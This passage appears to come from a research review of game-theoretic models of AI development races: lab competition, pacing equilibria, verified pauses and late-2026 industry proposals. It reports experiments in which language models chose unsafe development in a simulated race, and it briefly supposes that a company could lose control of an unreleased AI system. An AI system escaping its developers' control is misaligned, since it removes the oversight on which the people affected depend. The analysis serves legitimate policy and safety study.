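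Suppose each project also carries a 1 percent risk of an accident that would cost each lab $100 million. After subtracting its own expected loss of $1 million, the second lab still gains $0.25 million by joining. It ignores the $1 million expected loss that its project imposes on the first lab.

A race can be too fast for the developers without being too fast for everyone, because customers may also benefit from the discovery. If they would gain $15 million beyond what they pay, the discovery is worth $45 million in all, and the second project adds $11.25 million. Without the accident risk, the project costs less than that, so the race is bad for the labs but good overall. With the accident risk, the project costs $12 million, which is more than it adds. Whether the race is good overall may therefore depend on fairly small changes in the numbers.

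Duplication is probably the hardest of these effects to judge for AI, because it depends on how similar the labs' lines of research are. Secrecy increases duplication, since rivals have to rediscover what the leader already knows.

### How fast three labs would race

Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* quantifies the competition for customers and the shared danger but leaves out duplication. It models three labs over the period in which their AI rises from the bottom to the top of Gan's capability scale. Each lab chooses a fixed share of its computing power to use for capability research. Another 5 percent goes to safety research, and the rest goes to serving customers.

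In the main scenario, the commercial prize is half of the value at stake, and the labs share the other half equally whatever order they finish in. A lab that finishes a year ahead of two tied rivals wins the prize 55 percent of the time, compared with a third of the time if all three tie.

Safety knowledge builds up over time, so a slower lab has more of it at each level of capability, which makes each step less dangerous. But the lab also spends more months running systems that are already dangerous. Slowing down reduces the total shared risk of catastrophe only if the added knowledge lowers the risk by more than the extra months raise it, as it does in Gan's main scenario.

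Gan measures the benefit of delay by *V*, the amount by which one more month would cut the total disaster hazard over the whole period. If the labs decide together, they lose only the discount rate, *r*, from a month of delay, so they keep slowing down until *V* has fallen to *r*.

A racing lab makes a different calculation. With *N* labs, it counts only *V*/*N* of the benefit, because the rest goes to its rivals. A month of delay costs it *r* and also reduces its chance of winning the prize. If *π* is the prize's share of the total value and *κ* measures how much a head start improves a lab's odds, the lab stops slowing down when

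*V*/*N* = *r* + *κπ*(*N* − 1)/*N*,

which is the same as

*V* = *Nr* + *κπ*(*N* − 1).

In the main scenario, *N* is 3, *r* is 0.25 percent a month, *κ* is 0.075 and *π* is one half. A racing lab therefore accepts another month of delay only if it cuts the cumulative hazard by at least about 8.3 percentage points. Labs that decide together would accept the same delay for a cut of 0.25 points, about a thirty-third as much.

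| Situation | Computing power used for capability research | Length of the period, months | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| The labs race | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Each lab counts all the danger from its own research | 3.1% | about 37 | 33% |
| Speed does not affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| The labs follow a common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

Research shares fall much more than speed does because computing power doubles every six months in the scenario, so a slower lab has far more computing power later. If the common rule could delay the end of the period by at most a year, the labs would choose a research share of 7.7 percent. The period would then last 30 months, with a 47 percent risk of catastrophe.

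The 69 months is a result of the model, while the 18 months is an input that Gan took, along with the 75 percent risk, from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Gan also assumed that racing labs put half of their computing power into capability research, and set *κ* at the value that makes this share each lab's best choice. The model therefore shows how strongly a head start would have to affect the prize for labs to race this fast, given the other assumptions, but it cannot show that real labs do so.

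### The contest or the shared danger

How much of the excess speed the contest for the prize seems to cause depends on whether we remove it first or second. Removing it first cuts the risk of catastrophe from 75 to 12 percent, which is 91 percent of the reduction that a common rule would achieve. If we first make each lab count all the danger from its own research, the risk falls from 75 to 33 percent, and removing the contest then accounts for only 39 percent of the total reduction. The contest's average share over the two orders is 65 percent.

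The order matters because the effects of the two causes multiply. A lab that counts only a third of the danger behaves as if every benefit of speed were three times as large, including its better chance of winning the prize. Removing either cause therefore slows the labs a great deal, and we can't assign a fixed percentage of the race to each. Publishing all findings immediately, as discussed earlier, would remove both causes.

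The split also depends on how dangerous the technology is. If the risk at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, the contest's average share falls to 44 percent, and the shared danger becomes the more important cause. Below about 12 percent, the contest is no longer needed to explain the assumed pace, because the labs would put more than half of their computing power into capability research even if speed had no effect on the prize. The danger would be small relative to the benefit of earlier profits. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5 to 10 percent, though these estimates do not assume a race at full speed.

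### More labs, and restraint by one

In the main scenario, adding labs makes each one race harder because it bears a smaller share of the danger and has more rivals to take the prize from.

| Number of labs | Capability research | Length of the period, months | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 27.7 | 53% |
| 3 | 50% | 18.0 | 75% |
| 4 or 5 | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |

These figures assume that the total danger at a given pace does not depend on the number of labs. If each new lab instead adds its own danger, every lab always takes into account the full harm its research could do to itself, and labs may put less into research as their number grows. Total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated, because more labs are doing dangerous work.

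A lab that slows down alone can reduce the risk of catastrophe only a little. Suppose one of the three labs cuts its research to the 0.06 percent that a common rule would require, and the other two respond in their own best interest. They slow from 50 to 35 percent, and the risk falls from 75 to 57 percent. This drop is 27 percent of the reduction that the common rule would achieve. A smaller cut, to 10 percent, lowers the risk to 68 percent.

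The rivals' response is the less certain part of this result. Gan finds that when all three labs behave almost alike, rivals slow down if the prize is large compared with the labs' other profits and speed up if it is small. The main scenario lies exactly on the boundary between these two cases.

### The value that developers do not capture

Gan's calculation counts the risk of catastrophe but not customers' gains. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* does the reverse and concludes that AI developers invest too little.

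When a developer improves its model, the businesses and programmers who buy access gain more than they pay, while rival developers lose profit. The paper estimates that the rivals' loss equals 74 percent of the buyers' gain after payment. Buyers and rivals together therefore gain overall, and the developer has too little reason to make the improvement.

The 74 percent follows from market shares on OpenRouter. Three leading developers each have about 27 percent of the market, and other models have the remaining 19 percent. If the improved model draws customers from all the others in proportion to their shares, 54 of every 73 new customers, or 74 percent, come from the two leading rivals. The other 19 come from models outside the leading group, so no leading developer loses profit on them. Different estimates of how customers respond to prices give ratios from 15 to 89 percent.

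This is reasonable evidence that taking customers from rivals does not by itself make AI investment excessive. It applies only to a market where buyers can switch easily, and it assumes that rivals do not change their plans in response. The conclusion could reverse if better models brought even a modest risk of a very large loss.

### The release race

The paper accounts for rivals' responses by using the release game described earlier, which has two identical developers. The best technology available to them improves at a steady rate. Each month, a developer either pays a fixed cost to release a model at this frontier or lets its current model age.

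Developers in this game do better by jumping ahead and then resting than by matching each other's every step, which is why the lead alternates. By the paper's estimates, a developer with 27 percent of the market would rise to 46 percent if it moved a little ahead of its rivals and drop to 14 percent if it fell behind by the same amount. Spending half its time in each position would give it an average of 30 percent, which is more than the 27 percent it gets by staying level.

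The next table gives the number of releases per developer each year. The cartel maximises the two developers' joint profit, and the planner maximises that profit plus buyers' gains.

| Cost of a release, share of annual market revenue | Cartel | Competing developers | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 4 | 6 | 12 |
| 0.6–0.8% | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| 1–3% | 1.5–2 | no stable equilibrium | 6 |
| 4% | 1.3 | 1.5 | 4 |
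| 6% | 1.1 | 1.2 | 4 |

When a release costs between 1 and 3 percent of annual revenue, each developer's best response keeps changing as the other adjusts, so the calculation never converges. The paper considers only strategies without randomness, and an equilibrium might exist if developers sometimes chose at random. This limitation matters because the paper puts the cost of an actual release between a few tenths of a percent and a few percent of annual revenue, which overlaps this range.

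Wherever there is an equilibrium, competing developers release models more often than a cartel would, to their own detriment. Their customers would still benefit from faster releases, and the planner would release more often than the developers do. Giving buyers' gains less weight narrows the gap between the planner and the developers but does not reverse it. At a release cost of 4 percent, the planner then chooses three releases a year, twice as many as the developers.

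But the game covers only the timing of releases. In the game, the frontier advances at the same rate whatever the developers do, so it cannot show whether they do too much research. A planner who wants frequent releases might still want slower progress in the underlying technology.

When a model includes both customers and danger, a joint expansion by competing firms can either lower or raise human welfare. In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026), firms choose how much AI capacity to install despite a risk they all share. With one sector in the economy, a small joint expansion beyond the competitive level lowers welfare. In an example with two sectors, expanding one of them raises welfare, and about 94 percent of the gain comes through prices. Welfare rose in 25 of 27 variations of this example. In 11 of those 25, the expansion also increased the risk, but the economic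 benefit outweighed it.

### The origin of the safe-or-unsafe race

All of these models assume that developers work out their best choices. Experiments can test how people actually respond when going faster is risky, and several use a game from *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019). In each round, a team develops its technology either safely at a speed of 1 or unsafely at a higher speed, *s*, because skipping precautions saves time, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model. A team that is always unsafe has a probability *p* of a setback that destroys its earnings, and a team that is unsafe half the time has half that risk.

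In a short race, the final prize matters far more than earnings along the way. If two teams are both unsafe, they reach it *s* times as fast but keep it only with probability 1 − *p*. They would both be better off safe if *s*(1 − *p*) is less than 1, or

*p* > 1 − 1/*s*.

Unsafe behaviour can spread even then. Suppose a team meets safe and unsafe rivals equally often. If it is unsafe, it wins the whole prize against a safe rival and half against an unsafe one. If it is safe, it gets half against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one. Unsafe teams therefore earn more whenever 3*s*(1 − *p*) is greater than 1, and safe behaviour spreads only if

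*p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*).

When unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast, the two thresholds are 33 and 78 percent. Between them, all teams would do better if they all developed safely, but teams that copy the most successful ones end up developing unsafely. Below 33 percent, the teams earn more by taking the risk, so a rule requiring safety would make them worse off. Han and colleagues found similar results when a setback also harms the other teams, but they do not count harm to people outside the race.

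### The experiment with people

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han had pairs of people play a version of this game online. Unsafe development moved a player forward 1.5 steps per round instead of one and gave a larger immediate payoff.

| Player's payoff per round | Rival safe | Rival unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Player safe | 1 | 0.6 |
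| Player unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

Players who finished level split the final prize of 100. Any winner or tied player then risked a setback that would wipe out everything they had earned. The chance of a setback was a maximum risk multiplied by the share of rounds in which the player had been unsafe. The maximum was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

The large final prize makes a single unsafe move very tempting. In a nine-round race, two players who always play safe earn 59 each. If one player makes a single unsafe move, that player finishes half a step ahead and earns 110.4, while the other earns 8.6. Even with a maximum risk of 90 percent, one unsafe round in nine brings only a 10 percent chance of a setback, so the unsafe player still expects to earn about 99.

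Of 471 people recruited, 340 completed the experiment. The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely at a maximum risk of 90 percent than at 60 percent, but found no difference. People's general attitudes to risk, measured in a separate task, did not predict their choices either. People played unsafely somewhat more often when the maximum risk was only 10 percent, a condition the researchers added later.

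A rival's behaviour had a clearer effect. In an analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 people, players' odds of choosing unsafe development were roughly twice as high if their rival had chosen it in the previous round.

The evidence that falling behind makes people less safe is weaker than the title suggests. After a round in which both players were safe, being one step further behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third, but this result was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. After a round in which the player was unsafe, the pattern disappeared or reversed. In simpler analyses that did not let the pattern vary with previous moves, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to be unsafe. Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned these comparisons in advance, and they caution that a player's position is partly a result of earlier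 choices.

The experiment also tests only part of the theory. Every player had a rival, so the results cannot show how much less risk people would take without one. A setback harmed only the player who had taken the risk, so the experiment did not test how people treat a danger they share with others.

### The same game with language models

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study, tested seven language models by having each play the game against copies of itself. It compared 60 sequences of play from each model with 340 from the human experiment. In the first five rounds, people played unsafely 56 percent of the time. The models' rates ranged from 17 percent for GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with Claude Sonnet 5 at 22 percent and Claude Opus 5 at 33 percent. Each model tended to repeat a few patterns of play, whereas people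 varied widely.

Falling behind had no consistent effect on how often the models made unsafe choices. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano made unsafe choices 20 percent of the time when leading and 33 percent when last. When the researchers told it to act as an executive who liked taking risks, the rates were 63 percent when leading and 50 percent when last. GPT-5.4-nano made unsafe choices about 85 percent of the time in any position unless the researchers gave it a different character to play. Such instructions could change a model's rate of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, far more than its position in the race did.

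It is also unclear whether the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues checked comprehension in detail only for a different model, Qwen2.5-7B, which correctly answered 97 percent of questions about the rules but only 17 percent of those about expected payoffs. The game results are therefore a poor guide to how AI companies would behave, and even to how the same models would behave under a different description of the game.

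### What capital spending can show

Technology companies are spending so much on AI that the race can look out of control. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent more than $210 billion on capital investment in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). They expect to spend $720–740 billion over the whole year: about $220 billion at Amazon, $195–205 billion at Google, $170 billion at Microsoft and $135–145 billion at Meta. The total is nearly three times the level of two years ago, according to *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026).

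Some of this spending would happen without rivalry. The companies use data centres to serve existing customers as well as to train new models, and they rent capacity to others. A monopolist that expected strong demand would also build many data centres. To show that racing made spending excessive, one would need to know how much the companies would have invested if they had decided together, which nobody can observe.

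*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* estimates that only 14 to 24 percent of yearly spending on new model versions adds to the models' total value. The rest replaces value that existing models lose when better ones appear. But customers get those better models, so spending that only preserves a developer's position may still be worthwhile for them.

In Gan's scenario, a race could not be detected from capital spending, because the labs' computing power doubles every six months whether they take 18 months or 69. Only the share they use for capability research changes. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* cites 2025 estimates for OpenAI of $8.3 billion for research computing and $8.0 billion for running models for users. Research is about 51 percent of the two combined, close to the 50 percent that Gan assumed for racing labs.

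Even this does not show that OpenAI was moving too fast. Labs that decided together would cut the share almost to zero if the risk of catastrophe were 75 percent. But by Gan's formulas, they would choose about 50 percent themselves if the risk at full speed were around 4 percent.

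## When a leader can slow down without losing

In January 2026, Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would advocate a pause in AI development if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, agreed but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Fudenberg and Koh open *Racing to Ruin* with this exchange. If both men meant it, each keeps racing because he expects to lose if he slows down alone.

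A leader that is far enough ahead can slow down alone. In the main scenario of Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock*, the leading country could pause for 12 months without being overtaken, and if it kept doing safety research, the chance of a global catastrophe would fall from 80 percent to 29 percent. If both countries paused for 12 months, the risk would be only slightly lower, at 27 percent, but a joint pause can last longer, and one of 24 months would cut the risk to 7 percent. These figures hold only if the first country to finish developing the technology ends the danger from both. If instead each country's programme stays dangerous until it finishes, a joint 24-month pause would leave the risk at 79 percent.

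The leading companies have much less room to slow down. At the start of September 2026, OpenAI was less than a point behind Anthropic on Epoch AI's index. A company in Anthropic's position can keep its lead through a long slowdown only if its closest rivals slow down too.

### When stopping is worth more than racing

In *Racing to Ruin*, two firms develop their technology at the same fixed speed, and each decides when to stop for good. A firm that has stopped keeps profiting from its existing technology, but it earns less as its rival advances. The disaster hazard, *λ*, depends on the more advanced of the two technologies and disappears once both firms have stopped.

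Suppose a firm earns *π* a year, the discount rate is *r*, and its rival's technology stays where it is. If the firm stops now, its position is worth *π*/*r*. If it continues for a short time *t* and then stops, it collects *πt* in the meantime and survives with probability 1 − *λt*. Its profit will then be higher by a fraction *αt*, where *α* is the proportional growth in profit from a year of development. Ignoring terms in *t*², continuing is worth

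*π*/*r* + (*α* − *λ*)*tπ*/*r*.

The firm should therefore continue while *α* is greater than the hazard *λ* and stop once *λ* reaches *α*. If another year of development would raise profits by 10 percent, it is worth a 5 percent risk of losing everything but not a 15 percent risk. The discount rate affects how much is at stake but not the decision.

Competition raises *α*, because a firm that advances also takes customers from its rival. Suppose a year of development makes the market 5 percent more valuable and, when the firms are level, also wins a firm enough customers to add another 10 percent to its profit. Suppose too that the hazard starts at 3 percent a year and grows by about 22 percent a year. A firm with a fixed share of the market would stop after 2.6 years, when the hazard reached 5 percent. Two level rivals would each be willing to continue until it reached 15 percent, after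 8.0 years.

If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, the race cannot go past 8.0 years. At that point, gaining on a rival that has stopped is no longer worth the risk for either firm. A firm that stops therefore knows that its rival will stop too, which ends the danger, whereas continuing would at best let it gain on a rival that has stopped. Fudenberg and Koh note that the argument extends to more than two firms.

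They also found a lower limit, the point where a firm would stop if its rival had never advanced. In the example, this limit is 5.9 years, so even the most restrained equilibrium lasts more than twice as long as the 2.6 years without competition for customers.

The upper limit prevents an endless race but does not make the race safe. The chance that the disaster has happened is 45 percent by 8.0 years, compared with just under 10 percent by 2.6 years.

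### Slow detection and distrust

A firm that stops first is exposed until its rival notices. Its profits shrink as the rival advances, and the danger continues. Take a case where a firm's own development raises its profit by 25 percent a year, its rival's lowers it by 20 percent, the hazard is a constant 50 percent a year, and the discount rate is 10 percent. For each dollar of current annual profit, a firm's position is worth

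- $10.00 if both stop now,
- $1.82 if both race forever,
- $1.25 if it stops and its rival never does.

A firm that stops first can expect something between $1.25 and $10.00, depending on how soon its rival notices and stops too. If the average delay is too long, this falls below $1.82, and neither firm will stop while it expects the other to keep going. Racing forever is then self-enforcing, even though it leads to certain disaster and both firms would be far better off stopping. With *β* as the rate at which a rival's development lowers a firm's profit, the critical delay is

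(*λ* − *α* + *β*)/(*rα*).

Here that is 18 years, or 10 years with a hazard of 30 percent. An AI company would probably notice much sooner that a rival had stopped releasing better models, so slow detection alone seems unlikely to cause an endless race under conditions like these.

Even when detection is fast, firms delay stopping because each would rather stop second. If detection takes a month on average, stopping second is worth 34 cents more than stopping first. But each month that both keep racing costs each firm about 38 cents, so neither has a reason to wait much more than a month. Fudenberg and Koh prove more generally that when detection is fast enough, the expected overshoot is about as long as the detection delay.

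Distrust does more damage. If each firm thinks its rival might be a type that never stops, then even when they plan to stop at an agreed moment, each is tempted to keep going until it has proof that the other has stopped. Faster detection strengthens this temptation because it shortens the wait for proof, but it also makes stopping first safer.

The table shows the combined effect if each firm believes there is a one-in-eight chance that its rival is willing to stop.

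| Average detection delay | Outcome when both firms are in fact willing to stop |
|---|---|
| 5 years | They may stop together at an agreed moment or race forever |
| 2 years | They always race forever |
| 1 month | The chance that they race forever is at most 27% |

With a two-year detection delay, firms lose so little by waiting for proof that a joint stop fails, but stopping first is still too risky. Better monitoring can therefore make matters worse before it makes them better. If each firm thinks the chance that its rival is willing to stop is below 6.5 percent, even instant detection cannot prevent a race to disaster. This threshold is low because the example is so dangerous that even a small chance of ending the race is valuable. With a hazard of 30 percent, the threshold is about 14 percent.

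### Slowing down and speeding up again

Real companies usually have options other than racing or stopping forever. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, also by Fudenberg and Koh, two firms can develop a technology at any speed up to a maximum and change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a constant fraction *g* of that maximum. The technology is dangerous only while the more advanced firm is past the safety threshold, the level of development that safety research can handle.

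Both firms racing at full speed may be an equilibrium. Another possible equilibrium is pacing, which has different rules for different positions:

- A follower always races to catch up.
- A leader races to a chosen distance above the safety threshold, then pauses until either safety research or the follower catches up with it.
- Firms that are level on the threshold advance together at the speed of safety research.
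- Level firms above the threshold pause if safety research is close behind and race if it is too far behind.

When the hazard above the threshold is constant, we can find the conditions for each equilibrium by comparing profit growth with hazard, as before. If both firms slow from full speed to *g*, each loses (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) a year in profit growth and avoids the hazard. Pacing together is therefore better than racing if

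*λ* > (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*).

A leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing gives up more, because the rival's progress goes on reducing its profit. This is worthwhile only if

*λ* > (1 − *g*)*α*.

If *α* is 40 percent a year, *β* is 30 percent, and safety research advances at half the maximum speed, the two cutoffs are 5 and 20 percent.

| Hazard above the safety threshold | Equilibria |
|---|---|
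| Below 5% a year | Racing, but not lasting joint pacing |
| 5–20% a year | Both racing and pacing |
| Above 20% a year | Pacing, but not constant racing |

In the middle range, a leader's choice depends on what it expects the follower to do after catching up. Take a hazard of 10 percent, a discount rate of 15 percent and a leader that is exactly on the safety threshold, with a lead equal to six months of full-speed progress. If it slows to the pace of safety research, the follower draws level after a year. For each dollar of current annual profit, the leader's position is worth

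- $8.67 if it slows down and the follower then paces too,
- $6.67 if both race from the start,
- $6.08 if it slows down, but both race once they are level.

The leader in this model can give up its entire lead and still be better off than if it kept racing, provided the follower will slow down too. A leader more than about 1.6 years ahead would rather keep racing, because it would give up too much profit during the long wait for the follower. If the hazard is constant, a leader never gains by racing a little further before it slows down, but it may gain if the hazard rises with the distance above the threshold.

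Faster safety research makes pacing easier. If safety research advanced at 80 percent of the maximum speed, the cutoffs would fall to 2 and 8 percent, because keeping to the threshold would slow the leader so little.

Markov equilibria exclude threats to punish a rival for past behaviour, but allowing such threats does not help much here. Firms that start level will still pace permanently only if they prefer pacing together to racing together. Below the 5 percent cutoff they do not, so no threat of renewed racing can sustain permanent pacing.

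### Why hidden models make pacing harder

A company can advance in secret by keeping new models to itself. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* considers a case in which firms deploy their models after a lag. A firm that breaks an agreement to pace development can then race for the whole lag before its rival sees anything, and it keeps the lead it gained even if the rival starts racing too.

In the example with a 10 percent hazard, pacing can hold with a lag of up to 40 months. With a 6 percent hazard, the limit is only about 8 months, because the firms gain less from pacing and a modest secret lead is enough to tempt them. OpenAI held back GPT-4 for almost 8 months. If the hazard is above 20 percent, pacing can hold with any lag.

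The model assumes that a hidden capability poses no danger until the firm deploys it. That probably understates the danger for AI, since a company might lose control of an AI system it has never released. The model also leaves out the fact that an unreleased system can help with research.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators who work inside AI companies could shorten the lag. In their earlier paper, however, faster detection can also encourage distrustful firms to wait for proof. The later model, unlike the earlier one, has no firms that would race whatever their rivals did. Evaluators are therefore most likely to help if companies already believe their rivals would slow down too.

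### Why a verified pause has a time limit

Rival governments have even less reason to trust each other, so an agreement between them would need inspections. Gan asks how long such an agreement could last if both countries stop capability research but continue safety research.

The gap between the countries stays the same during the pause, but their computing power keeps growing, so a country that secretly resumes research late in the pause can advance faster than one that resumes at the start. Gan uses "response window" to mean the time the other country has to detect this and respond. In the main scenario, the leader's response window equals the time the follower would need to catch up, which shrinks as the pause goes on.

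Whether the countries will keep to the agreement depends on four outcomes. Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it advances secretly and gets away with it, 1.0 if both race, and 0.6 if it waits while the other advances. If a country that cheats is caught in time, the other resumes development and both get the racing payoff of 1.0. Let *q* be the chance of being caught. Cheating does not pay if

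2.5 ≥ 1.0*q* + 3.2(1 − *q*),

which requires *q* to be at least 32 percent.

Inspections have to reach this chance of detection within the response window, so a shorter window requires more intensive inspections. Inspections cost each country 27 times the monthly detection rate. A country gains 1.5 from cooperating instead of racing, so it will pay for a detection rate of at most 1.5/27, or 5.6 percent a month.

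| Months into the pause | Response window, months | Detection rate needed, per month | Payoff after paying for inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 3.2% | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 4.5% | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 5.4% | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 6.7% | 0.70 |

At a detection rate of 5.6 percent a month, inspectors need 6.9 months to have a 32 percent chance of catching a cheat. The window shrinks to 6.9 months at month 18.9. After that, inspections could still deter cheating, but both countries would rather race than pay for them.

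The date depends heavily on assumptions. In the main case, the planned pause lasts 36 months, development resumes without delay, and the follower has a fixed 12 months to respond if the leader cheats. Gan varies these and other assumptions.

| Change from the main case | Last month in which cooperation can work |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Inspections cost half as much | 31.8 |
| Inspections cost twice as much | Never works |
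| Resuming development takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| The follower verifiably matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never works |

Gan chose the payoffs for illustration, so 18.9 months is not a forecast of how long a treaty would last. At the minimum inspection rate that makes cheating unprofitable, a secret advance would still succeed 68 percent of the time. A government that feared being overtaken would probably demand a much higher rate.

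The assumption that overtaking the paused leader is decisive is also doubtful. In Gan's scenario, a follower that cheats from the first day gets ahead, but the leader resumes on schedule and still finishes first. Cheating is then worth 3.2 only if a temporary lead is very valuable, for example because a country could use it to gain an advantage before either side finishes.

The general point is more certain than the date. If computing power keeps growing, inspectors who check only whether the capability gap has changed will miss the growing danger of a rapid breakout. A long pause would need inspections that improve over time, limits on new computing power, or a planned restart.

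### The proposals of late 2026

AI companies' proposals in late 2026 were mostly for pacing development rather than stopping it. In September, Amodei proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). First, AI companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its rivals.

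Amodei argues that extra time is more useful now than it was in 2023 because researchers can study today's models to learn how AI goes wrong. In the terms of *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, he is claiming that safety research now makes good progress while capabilities are held back. Without that progress, a slowdown would only postpone the danger.

Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called for legislation including a speed limit on using AI to improve AI. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to help build the next one. The proposed law would require a wait of 60 to 90 days (Parekh, *AI*, 2026). Anthropic's wait could grow over time (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, 2026).

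If *f*′ is about 0.03 a month, as roughly estimated earlier, a 14-day wait would slow research by only 1 to 2 percent, because researchers would be working with models two weeks out of date. A wait of 60 to 90 days would slow it by 6 to 9 percent. The effect would grow if AI took over more of the research, so a fixed wait would slow development most when the feedback was strongest.

Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that Anthropic put off the main training of its next model until at least January. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that the company was moving more than 100 staff to safety work and that Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial". The frontier has recently advanced 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, so six weeks equals about 1.6 points. That is more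 than Anthropic's lead over OpenAI in September, but most estimates put Chinese developers four to eight months behind, which is much longer than the delay. Anthropic could therefore lose first place among American companies without Chinese developers catching up.

OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made a different proposal on the same day as Amodei's second essay. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), they want AI companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Each limit resembles the safety threshold in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, except that firms in the model know exactly where the threshold is and how close they are to it.

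OpenAI suggested measuring capability by perplexity, or how well a model predicts text. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) with Anthropic's own figures and an offer to collaborate. But Kaplan argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). An agreement needs a good measure as much as honest reporting, because a company that can make its models more capable without changing their score on the agreed measure can build a hidden lead, just as it can by delaying deployment.

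In September 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Its voluntary commitments mainly concern oversight, and Amodei writes that it advocates steps similar to embedded evaluators. Six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have since agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of December (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). Auditors could help companies detect when a rival speeds up, but this supports pacing only if the companies have also agreed on a pace and expect one another to keep to it.

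Leicht (2026) argues in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody yet knows what pacing would mean in practice or how to enforce it. The models support this concern because their results depend on how fast safety research moves, how large the hazard is and how long it takes to detect a violation, and no proposal yet includes reliable figures for all three.

### Whether pacing protects the leaders

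Some critics suspect that leading companies want to slow down to protect their position. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition can make AI more dangerous but asks whether the industry should regulate itself. Karpf notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when Amodei called for a slower pace.

Economic theory gives this suspicion some support. In the release game described earlier, two developers that could act as a cartel would release models less often and earn more, while their customers would be worse off. A company may therefore welcome a joint slowdown even if its products pose no danger.

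Fudenberg and Koh's formula for joint pacing leads to the same conclusion if we change one assumption. They assume that each firm gains more from its own progress (*α*) than it loses from its rival's (*β*), so equal progress raises both firms' profits and they would slow down only because of danger. If *β* were greater than *α* instead, the cutoff (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) would be negative, and both firms would gain from slowing down even with no hazard. A company's support for pacing is therefore weak evidence that AI is dangerous, and equally weak evidence that the danger is invented.

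How much an agreement protects the leaders depends on its terms. A cap on model capability holds back the leaders first and lets followers catch up, as in the pacing equilibrium. If every company must slow down by the same proportion, the ranking stays the same. Requiring audits and evaluators could also protect large companies, because small ones would find the costs harder to bear. Applying these requirements only to developers near the frontier would reduce that problem.

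Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects instead to Anthropic's strategy of raising the industry's safety standards by leading it. Amodei acknowledges that being ahead also speeds up the field, and that a company can influence its rivals' standards without being first, though less strongly. Mowshowitz therefore doubts that the better standards make up for the faster race.

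### Foreign rivals

An agreement among American companies leaves out foreign developers. Gan's common rule for labs in one country cut the risk of catastrophe to 6 percent when they had no foreign rival, but it would let a foreign rival overtake them after about 14 months. If the labs must also keep their lead, and hold safety research at its usual share, the best constant research share rises from 0.06 to 2.5 percent of their computing power. The global risk is then 57 percent, and more than half of it comes from the foreign rival.

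Some domestic rules could increase the global risk. Gan considers a rule that makes a country's labs do research with models that are a fixed number of months old, much like Amodei's proposed speed limit. The rule lowers the risk created by the leader's own development from 75 to 68 percent. But when the follower keeps racing, it raises the global risk, because it slows the leader most near the end, when the follower can catch up by building a highly capable and less safe system. A short wait such as Anthropic's would presumably have a much smaller effect on both risks.

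Amodei rejects a complete pause partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He wants the United States to seek coordination with China while keeping its chip export controls. Anthropic likewise argues that democracies must stay ahead and should not help China catch up. Mowshowitz thinks the United States already has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. The Toda Peace Institute, a research organisation, replies that risks this large require rules that reach beyond a coalition of democracies, and proposes a United Nations process to work out how to verify compliance.

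Restricting a rival while seeking its cooperation has mixed effects. Slower copying lets the leader pause alone for longer. In Gan's scenario, halving the copying rate would extend the longest such pause enough to reduce global risk from 29 to 18 percent. Limiting the follower's computing power also lengthens the response window, so a verified pause can last longer.

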